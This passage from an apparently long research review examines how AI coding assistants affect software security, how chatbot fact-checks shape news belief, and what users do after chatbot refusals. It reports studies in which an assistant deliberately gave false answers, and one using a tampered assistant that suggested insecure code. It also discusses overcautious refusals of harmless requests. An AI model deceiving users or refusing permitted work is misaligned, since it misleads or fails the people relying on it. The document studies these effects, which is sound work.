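The 10% is therefore the largest increase the researchers were willing to tolerate, not an increase they measured. Later summaries sometimes confuse the two. For example, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant as "increasing critical security bugs by at most 10%".

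Unlike Perry's study, this one also examined five programs written entirely by the model the students had used. Students alone, students with the assistant, and the model alone all averaged about two severe bugs per function. In the assisted group, students wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the model's suggestions were about as buggy as the students' own code.

This makes the model-level results less worrying, because the code that Copilot's suggestions replace also contains many flaws. However, programs written with the assistant were more likely to have one kind of bug, in which a program uses a piece of memory after releasing it. The researchers traced this bug in 24 assisted programs, and in 17 of them it appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in the student's code.

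The total number of bugs can also increase without a rise in bugs per line. The assisted students finished more functions, and their code contained about 450 severe bugs, compared with about 300 in the control group's. Whether this counts as harm depends on what would have happened to the functions the control group left unfinished. If somebody else had written them later, they would probably have had bugs too.

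### Why the two studies differ

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47, mostly students (33 with AI) | 58 students (29 with AI) |
| Assistant | Separate window, answers on request | Suggestions while typing |
| Work | Five short tasks in three languages, two hours | One program in C, two weeks |
| Measure | Share of answers that are secure | Severe bugs per line |
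| Result | Less secure on four tasks of five | Increase above 10% ruled out for compiled code |

The choice of task probably explains much of the difference. Perry's only C task also showed no clear harm, so the two studies agree where they overlap. In the other four tasks, security mostly depends on knowing one fact, such as which library to use or that a database query needs a prepared statement. A programmer can find that fact with a web search but miss it by accepting the assistant's suggestion. Security in C depends more on checking every use of memory, which students did badly with or without the assistant.

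Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, says of his own study that a difference between the groups is harder to see when everyone makes many errors. He adds that the answer could be the opposite for the server side of a web application, where injection flaws are the main danger. He also notes that code can be no worse than the control group's and still be unsafe.

Both studies used models that are now obsolete, so their results do not show how much harm or benefit a current assistant brings. But their disagreement suggests that the effect depends on how the assistant's code compares with what the same person would otherwise have written, and a benchmark of the model alone measures only the assistant's code.

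### User studies with newer assistants

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 159 developers, mostly freelancers, who built part of a web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. The researchers gave each working solution one point for each of five common flaws it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

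These differences were not statistically significant, though the one between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065). They run in the opposite direction from Perry's. About 10% of solutions written with Gemini were open to SQL injection, compared with 21% written without it, and 19% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40%. Gemini made almost no difference to two less familiar flaws, which affected more than 80% of solutions in both groups. The results also show no sign of a ranking reversal between the two versions, although the researchers didn't test either version alone.

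Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two tasks in Java, one with Copilot running GPT-4o and one without AI. The harder task was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with their permission. With Copilot, 91% of developers got it working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 45% in 62 minutes without AI. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

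The number of working programs for the harder task therefore doubled from 10 to 20, and all of them had security flaws. A developer who can't get a program to work won't release it, so an assistant can increase the amount of insecure software in use without making any one program less secure. The experiment can't show whether that would happen, because the participants didn't release their programs.

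Only two developers deliberately raised security in their prompts. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". In the simpler task, this fixed 13 of the 14 cases in which the developer had allowed an outdated form of encryption, but only 42% of the cases in which the program failed to check that it was connected to the right server. In the Gmail task, Copilot didn't mention three of the flaws. Asking for security helps, but a developer who doesn't know which flaws to look for can't tell whether the assistant has missed some.

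Most developers in both conditions believed their code was secure. In the Gmail task, five developers without AI and two with it recognised that their solution was insecure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This study therefore doesn't confirm Perry's finding about overconfidence, though the finding remains plausible.

Jost and colleagues summarise two other experiments that add to the mixed evidence. Asare and colleagues found that Copilot helped 25 students and professionals write more secure code on a harder problem but had no effect on an easier one. Oh and colleagues found that professional developers wrote insecure code more often when given an assistant that had been tampered with to suggest it. Like the planted errors in the medical trials, this second experiment shows that people adopt bad suggestions, but not how often an ordinary assistant makes them.

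### Agents that write nearly all the code

GPT-4o is well behind current models, and many programmers now hand whole tasks to agents instead of accepting suggestions a few lines at a time. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined such work outside the laboratory and found that in 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code people saved to their projects. A scanner found vulnerabilities in code written almost entirely by agents at about 3.8 times the rate for code people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate for code people and agents wrote together.

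These results are observational. People may give agents different kinds of projects, or use them when they care less about security, and a scanner recognises only certain patterns. Still, the low rate in jointly written code suggests that the person's involvement may matter as much as the presence of AI.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) offers a possible reason, based on interviewing 15 professional engineers and observing them code. When they used AI, they tended to think about security while reviewing finished code rather than while writing it. An engineer who writes a database command has to decide how to insert the name, but may not notice that choice when reviewing 400 lines of an agent's code.

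It seems plausible that a coding agent could do better than an older assistant when each is tested alone, yet lead to less secure programs in use. An older assistant that suggests one line at a time makes more mistakes, but the programmer sees each line. An agent may make fewer mistakes, but all of them reach the finished program if nobody reads the code. There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigns programmers to an older assistant or a current agent and compares the security of their code. Where people have already stopped reading an agent's code, nearly all its mistakes reach the finished program, so a benchmark of the agent alone should predict the program's security fairly well.

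### Twice as many changes and no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling each engineer's accepted pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and AI accounted for about 90% of pull requests. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, had fallen slightly, so the results look reassuring at first.

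He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss many defects and incidents. Reverts are an especially weak measure of security because developers usually revert a change when it has visibly broken something. A database command open to SQL injection breaks nothing until somebody attacks it, which may happen years later, after the study has ended. Even when developers find such a flaw, they often fix the few lines responsible instead of reverting the whole change.

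Security problems could also multiply without moving the revert rate much. Suppose a company reverts 20 of every 1,000 changes, one of them for a security flaw. If security reverts tripled and nothing else changed, the rate would rise only from 2.0% to 2.2%. The total number of reverts can also grow without raising the rate. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but the revert rate didn't rise because the number of pull requests grew faster.

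Reverts also depend on people looking for problems, which people at this company did less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, so the drop in human review does not necessarily mean that reviewers trusted AI too much.

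Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be giving code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that work on AI and found that, by June 2026, reviewers wrote only 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. Comments on changes without detectable AI use had fallen almost as far, to 46%, so the decline isn't limited to AI-written code.

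To find out whether its code has become less secure, a company could have specialists search for flaws in random samples of changes from before and after it adopted AI, without telling them which were which. Sandoval and colleagues checked their students' code in much the same way, and needed 66 hours of work to read 63 short programs. Counting reverts takes less work because a company can do it automatically.

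## Readers using AI fact checks to judge the news

People who believe a false news story may never find out, so they have little chance to learn when to trust a chatbot's fact checks. In the best-known experiment, checks from an early version of ChatGPT did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Studies with newer models are more encouraging, though wrong verdicts still mislead people. In *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Conner-Simons cites Pew Research Center surveys in which one in five US teenagers regularly got news from chatbots.

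### Forty headlines and ChatGPT 3.5

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of 2,159 people in the US. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it on social media. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact checks, a ChatGPT check under every headline, ChatGPT checks they could open with a button, or checks written by people.

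| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines (20) | False headlines (20) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

These verdicts can produce very different scores depending on how they are counted. ChatGPT correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones. Excluding "unsure" answers, its accuracy was 84% (21 of 25). *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, counts every "unsure" as wrong and reports 52%. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so a safety test that looked only for endorsements of false news would have given it a perfect score.

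DeVerna and colleagues measured the effect on people using *discernment*, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 25% of the false ones has a discernment of 35 points.

People who saw ChatGPT's checks under every headline had 4.5 points less discernment than people who saw no checks. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 1. Despite ChatGPT's 90% score, its checks therefore did not measurably improve discernment, and a gain of more than about a point is unlikely. Discernment hardly changed among people who could choose whether to open the checks. Checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's checks also made no significant difference to discernment in sharing, while the human checks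 raised it by 9 points.

The human checks worked mainly by persuading people that true headlines were true. This accounts for 15.6 of the 18 points, and reduced belief in false headlines accounts for only about 2.4. ChatGPT's 90% score comes entirely from the false headlines, where even the human checks changed little. On the true headlines, where a good check could help most, ChatGPT gave the right verdict only three times. The result therefore doesn't show that people used a good fact-checker badly, because ChatGPT was good only at the less useful half of the task.

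### When ChatGPT was wrong or unsure

DeVerna and colleagues then compared people who saw every ChatGPT check with people who saw none, separately for each kind of verdict. Belief fell by 12.75 percentage points for true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false and rose by 9.12 points for false headlines that it labeled unsure. Weighted by the number of headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment.

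Both figures come from a randomised comparison, so they measure the causal effect of the checks for these headlines. But the first is based on four headlines and the second on two, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Other headlines could easily have given different results.

The second effect matters for safety testing because a grader would probably count an "unsure" answer as safe, since it makes no false claim and admits ignorance. ChatGPT often wrote that a reported event was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened. A reader who was about to dismiss the headline may take "it is possible" as partial support. A separate group of participants, who were asked about sharing, also became about 10 points more willing to share the same two headlines.

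If people generally read a hedge as support, as this explanation assumes, belief should also have risen for the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, but DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise for them. Two false headlines are too few to settle the question.

Readers also missed useful information in the "unsure" verdicts, 13 of which were on true headlines and only 2 on false ones. Someone who rejected only the headlines that ChatGPT called false would have believed 80% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones, a discernment of 70 points. But participants could not have known that most of the "unsure" headlines in this set were true, and that might not hold in another set.

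An AI's uncertainty can mislead professionals too. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), the economist Alex Moehring describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI to read chest X-rays. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologists were less accurate than they were without it. Moehring attributes this to the double counting described in the hiring section, since the radiologists and the AI had looked at the same image.

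The differences were larger among participants who could choose whether to open ChatGPT's checks, but they can't show what the checks caused. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people who opened the check were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. A correct warning is unlikely to have raised belief that much, and DeVerna and colleagues report no such rise among people who saw the same warnings automatically. People probably opened checks on headlines they already found believable. The comparison is also largely between two kinds of people, since about half of the participants opened nearly all the checks and the rest opened only a few. DeVerna told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that people may have ignored accurate checks after choosing to see them, which could be true even if the checks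 did no harm.

### Warnings that make other headlines more believable

A fact check can also change what people think of headlines it doesn't mention. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carry a warning, people believe the headlines without one slightly more. A missing warning could mean that nobody has checked the story, or that somebody checked it and found it true. Anyone who thinks the second is possible has a reason to believe the story more.

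In their first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered ratings of headlines with warnings by about 0.03 and raised ratings of those without by about 0.01. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, about one in five said it meant that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

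The effects were larger in a second study, which asked 1,568 people what they would share. With no labels, participants would have shared 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp, participants would have shared 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

Overall, the stamps still reduced the sharing of false headlines, from about 30% to 21%. But if the two effects stayed the same size, a fact-checker that caught fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news. The threshold is probably lower on most real platforms, because the researchers told participants that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked, which makes a missing stamp more reassuring than it would be where people expect few checks.

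When Pennycook and colleagues added a "TRUE" stamp to most of the true headlines, people could tell that a headline without a stamp was unchecked, and the effect disappeared.

A model-level test can't detect the implied truth effect because it scores each verdict separately. A model that catches 90% of false stories may make the other 10% more believable, and the harm depends on how many people see those stories among others with warnings. In DeVerna's experiment, every headline had a check, so the effect could not occur in its original form. But ChatGPT called 22 of the 40 headlines false, and next to so many warnings, readers may have taken "unsure" as approval.

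### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

ChatGPT usually gives reasons with its fact checks, which can make a wrong verdict more persuasive. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written about facts in Wikipedia and made deliberately hard to check. The researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) relevant Wikipedia passages and had it say whether each claim was true and explain why. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

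There were five groups of 16 people. The table shows how often each group judged claims correctly.

| What people saw | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with only the claim. ChatGPT therefore helped overall, and there was no benefit reversal. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

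Whether ChatGPT is worth using depends on what people would use instead. Compared with no help, its explanation raised accuracy by 26 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so it would help as long as it was wrong less than about 65% of the time. Compared with the passages, it raised accuracy by only 8 points when right and lowered it by 19 when wrong, so it would be better only if it was wrong less than about 30% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong 22% of the time, not far below that limit. These thresholds are rough because each group had only 16 people.

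Seeing arguments for both sides helped people resist ChatGPT's errors, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT could write a persuasive case for a false claim, for example by inventing a higher ranking for a baseball manager. Adding the passages to the explanation seemed to help people a little when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but the difference could have been due to chance. People also took as long as they did with the passages alone.

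When people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation caught an error, it was usually because ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false a true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave is in the Bronx. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, so their remaining errors may be harder to catch.

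Error uptake could therefore rise as models improve. But it was already about 65% in this experiment, so a newer model that was wrong less than 14% of the time (65% of 22%) would mislead people less often even if they caught none of its mistakes.

### A video assistant that starts giving false answers

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model on material that takes longer to check. They asked 917 people questions about short YouTube videos on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant running Gemini 3 Flash. For one group with the assistant, it answered normally in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third.

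The false answers reduced accuracy to about 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, around 30 points lower than among people who had not watched it and had no assistant. Among people who had watched it, accuracy fell by only 5 to 9 points. Some of this difference may reflect who chose to watch, since careful people are more likely both to watch a video and to notice a wrong answer.

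People's confidence in their answers barely changed, averaging about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, the normal one or the deceptive one. A company that monitored its product by asking users how sure they were would not have noticed that the assistant had begun to mislead them.

The experiment resembles an attack or a sudden breakdown more than ordinary use, because over 90% of the assistant's third-round answers were wrong. When the assistant worked normally, it raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who hadn't watched the relevant part. This gain was about as large as the loss from false answers. If people responded the same way to occasional errors, the assistant would help those who don't watch as long as it was right more than about half the time.

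### Judging the news without AI after four weeks of help

Even an accurate fact-checker could leave people worse at judging the news without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new ones without its help.

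Accuracy was about 21 points higher after the discussion than before it. But when people judged new items alone at the end of a session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

This is weak evidence that the AI damaged their judgement. Every participant used the AI, so nobody knows whether people doing the same task without it would also have declined. Boredom, fatigue or a harder set of items could have had the same effect. If people had lost a skill, their accuracy should also have fallen at the start of the next session, before they used the AI. It fell by 6.8 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue within a session explains part of the decline.

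The 21-point gain also comes from unusually reliable help, because the researchers tested the AI on 55 items before the study and removed the six it got wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how people would have done with an assistant that sometimes said fake news was real.

### People who overrule a confident AI

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject an accurate AI's advice. In the online experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described in the hiring section, people who saw GPT-4o's probability estimates overrated their own judgement and relied too little on the AI when it was confident. The participants were US adults with no training in fact-checking, though Krass calls them "fact-checkers".

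GPT-4o alone would have judged 73.3% of the statements correctly, and people who saw its estimates judged 72.3% correctly. When GPT-4o gave a statement even odds of being true, people did better, and were right 62% of the time compared with 50% for GPT-4o. They did worse than GPT-4o when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%. Moehring, one of the researchers, told Krass that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it was 95% sure.

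People were often wrong even when they felt certain. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining statements made almost no difference.

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found a similar gap in another fact-checking task: 233 people with AI help averaged 66%, while the AI alone scored 70%. Professional fact-checkers might behave differently. The radiologists in Moehring's other experiment judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be typical of professionals, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice.

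These results seem to conflict with those of Si and Møller, whose participants accepted too many wrong answers, perhaps because Agarwal's participants saw only a number while Si's and Møller's received answers in fluent prose. But people can also make both mistakes with the same system. Si's participants rejected 13% of ChatGPT's correct verdicts and accepted 65% of its wrong ones.

### Results with newer models

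DeVerna told Dolan that the version of ChatGPT in the headline experiment was "now outdated", and a newer study reached a different result. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people could question a live chatbot about headlines from the previous six months, and this helped them tell true headlines from false ones. The paper suggests three reasons for the difference: the older ChatGPT was not set up for fact-checking and could not search the web, the headlines in the earlier experiment varied widely in age, and its participants saw only screenshots of ChatGPT's answers. All three changed at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. In the newer study, the chatbot's wrong verdicts still changed people's beliefs.

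*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) also reports a benefit from AI help. In its experiment on social networks, people who received chatbot replies tailored to them moved further towards the truth than people who did not.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to predict how accurate people would be with help from a much better model. GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the web, classified 86.4% of a sample of their statements correctly. They predict that people who see its estimates would be right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for people who see GPT-4o's estimates on the same sample. People would still do better with the better model, so the ranking would not reverse. But people who see GPT-4o's estimates would be about one percentage point more accurate than GPT-4o alone, while people who see GPT-5.6 Sol's would be more than three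 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

The prediction assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it comes from. The result could differ if they checked less because they knew the model was excellent, but it would not necessarily be worse, because these participants lost accuracy mostly by overruling the AI. GPT-5.6 Sol may also be more accurate than its score suggests. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

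The statements in that experiment were politically neutral facts from Wikipedia, which people may judge differently from news about a politician they dislike. For news, a model's errors on true stories need as much attention as its errors on false ones. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) measures how often four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, call real articles fake, the error that made DeVerna's participants doubt true headlines. But the models must answer "real" or "fake" and indicate any uncertainty in a separate credibility score, so the test can't show how often they would give readers a hedged answer, as ChatGPT did for most of the true headlines.

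## What people do after a chatbot refuses

A refusal gives people less information than ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts did. They have to drop the question or ask it somewhere else, and a model-level test ends before they do either. There is good evidence that people dislike refusals and some evidence that they go elsewhere after one, but very little evidence about whether they then come to harm.

### Why a refusal passes a safety test

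A safety grader looks for harmful content in a reply, and a one-line refusal contains none. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI scores safety and helpfulness separately. A reply is safe if the grader finds no violation of the company's content policy. Helpfulness runs from 1 to 4, and a flat refusal scores 1, the level for replies of no value. Someone who sees only the safety score can't tell a refusal from a safe, helpful answer.

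Some refusals clearly protect people. A person who wants to hurt others may give up or end up with a less useful source, and either outcome is safer for others. The worry that refusals push people to worse sources mainly concerns those who need correct information for themselves.

### The arithmetic of refusals

Suppose that model A answers every request and harms 2% of the people who ask. Model B refuses 40% of requests and harms 1% of the people it answers, so its answers harm 0.6% of everyone who asks. On a model-level test, B looks more than three times as safe. But suppose that half of the people it refuses turn to a source that harms 8% of its users, while the rest give up without harm. The other source then harms 1.6% of everyone who asked, and B's total is 2.2%. In general,

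total harm = (1 − r) × b + r × s × k

where *r* is the share of requests the model refuses, *b* is the harm rate of its answers, *s* is the share of refused people who switch, and *k* is the harm rate of the source they switch to.

| Refused people who switch | Harm from B's answers | Harm from the other source | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
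| 44% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The ranking reverses once about 44% of refused people switch to the other source, which brings the average harm after a refusal (*s* × *k*) to 3.5%. If the other source harmed fewer than 3.5% of its users, B would stay ahead even if everybody switched. That is quite possible for health questions, since people using ordinary sources did no worse than chatbot users in the Oxford trial.

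B also stays ahead if it rarely refuses. If it refused 5% of requests, its total would be 1.35% even if everyone it refused went to the 8% source. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly ever refused Anthropic's harmless prompts, but refusals are common in some fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused about 30% of biological research prompts on average.

The example understates the harm from refusals because it treats giving up as harmless, which isn't always true. Someone with chest pain who drops the question may stay at home. If 1% of the people who gave up came to harm, the ranking would flip at 36% instead of 44%.

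Even when the ranking flips, B may be better than no chatbot, which would make the example a ranking reversal without a benefit reversal. Suppose that without a chatbot, half of all these people would use the 8% source and the rest would do nothing, again without harm. Then 4% would be harmed, nearly twice B's total.

### How people rate refusals

The largest dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on 49,938 of these comparisons. It labelled 2,655 replies as refusals on ethical grounds. These refusals won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 16% for refusals that cited a lack of ability or information and 36% for ordinary answers.

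When people compared an ethical refusal with another model's ordinary answer, they preferred the refusal only 4% of the time. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of such comparisons. People minded refusals slightly less when the prompt was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Many of the unflagged prompts were minor, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games.

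These votes show that users dislike refusals, but dislike only weakly predicts switching. Arena users always get a second reply next to the refusal, and usually nothing in their lives depends on the answer. People may accept a refusal they dislike, or switch after a polite one because they still need an answer.

The wording of a refusal strongly affects how people rate it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated different replies to potentially harmful requests. Replies that gave general information without actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People's reasons for asking made almost no difference. A 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, cited in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), similarly found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained or redirected.

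*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people rated a series of AI replies. Some replies were correct, some were false and, in most groups, some were refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A developer who trained a model only to please these participants would therefore teach it to make up answers rather than refuse. These refusals came from a lack of knowledge, so the result may not apply to refusals on safety grounds.

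Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals make a model's other answers more believable, the way warnings on some headlines made the others more believable. They found no such effect. Explaining a refusal raised users' satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent.

### Where people say they went

The most detailed accounts come from people who used chatbots for emotional support. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals in the US. When ChatGPT refused to continue a discussion of religious practices, one user turned to Gemini, which offered some guidance but not in as much depth as the user wanted. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it had been right. A third understood that the response was meant to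 be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me".

Tang and colleagues also surveyed 53 users and professionals, who rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term ones, so people expected some of the distress to fade. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

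A referral to a professional is less useful to someone who has already sought professional help. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. One woman had called her local crisis line and got no help, but the chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional. Another participant had begun avoiding subjects that might trigger a warning. He kept using the chatbot instead of going elsewhere, but it can't respond to a problem he no longer mentions.

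*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh et al., 2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. One respondent became frustrated with these suggestions and went to sleep. However, 60% took a step that the researchers counted as positive, such as using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to someone they knew.

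Most of these conversations were probably not refusals, and 79% of respondents were satisfied with the AI. The survey would also miss the people whose crises ended worst. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people go on to a better source of help when a chatbot gives them a phone number.

Chatbots differ greatly in how long they keep recommending help to someone who doesn't want it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested this with a scripted user who repeatedly declined help and then changed the subject. After that, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended help again in 99.3% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.3%. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as a source of support. Because the user was scripted, the test can't show whether repeated recommendations get a real person to call someone or drive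 them away.

Evidence on other subjects is thinner:

- **AI companions.** *Technically Love* (2026) examined Reddit posts about romantic relationships with chatbots. Complaints about tighter filters often came with recommendations of apps with looser rules, and several writers left their app but kept using AI companions elsewhere. People who leave quietly, or stay, don't appear in such posts.
- **Elections and politics.** *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) found that Gemini declined even to answer "What are elections?" and suggested Google Search instead, but didn't record what users did. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes asking Copilot to summarise published work on AI in the Gaza war. Copilot refused, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries. This is one person's experience, but the switch was easy and there is no sign that it did any harm.
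- **Drug use.** *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* compared chatbots' advice on injecting more safely. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 listed many local services, but DeepSeek R1 wrongly warned against a type of filter that such services supply. A person who switches chatbots could therefore get better or worse advice than the first one would have given.

Switching chatbots after a refusal often helps the user because chatbots' rules differ so much. On the same prompts in *RefusalBench*, models' refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%.

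### Evidence from other restrictions

None of these studies followed people to their next source and measured whether they came to harm. For chatbots, the share of people who switch to another source and how often that source leads to harm are both guesses. For health questions, researchers could narrow these down by giving people a medical scenario and randomly assigning them to a chatbot that refuses, answers in part or answers fully. All participants could also use the web, and the researchers would compare their final decisions.

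Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from restrictions outside AI, and the clearest case of harmful displacement is the painkiller OxyContin. In August 2010 its manufacturer replaced the pills with a version that was harder to misuse. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the following month. It estimates that each opioid death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death, leaving the combined total unchanged.

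Powell and Pacula (2021) studied a longer period in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* and found worse effects. Overdose deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common before the change. They argue that the new pills helped illegal drug markets grow, and that these markets later spread fentanyl. If they are right, a product that was safer in itself led to more deaths.

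Laws that require pornography sites to check users' ages also moved people to other sites. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared US states with and without such laws. Searches fell by 51% for the largest site that complied and rose by 48% for the largest that didn't. Searches for the two sites started at different levels, so these figures don't show what share of people switched. They also measure searches rather than visits or harm.

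Bans on online communities have had mixed results. Reddit closed several abusive forums in 2015. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that many of the forums' members left the site, and that those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. The other Reddit forums they moved to did not become noticeably worse. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two other banned communities that moved to their own websites. Both became much less active, but members of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation after the move. Total harm rose only if the members' more extreme behaviour outweighed the fall in their numbers.

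The strongest evidence against displacement comes from Britain's gradual switch to non-toxic domestic gas after 1963, when gas poisoning accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. According to *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988), annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was increasing in most other European countries. The fall of about 2,000 is equal to most of the gas suicides in 1963. The total would not have fallen if everyone had turned to another method.

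These cases differ partly because dependence on opioids continues when one pill becomes harder to misuse, whereas a suicidal crisis often passes. The reach of the restriction also matters, since the change in the gas supply eventually covered every home, but the age checks left rival sites easy to visit.

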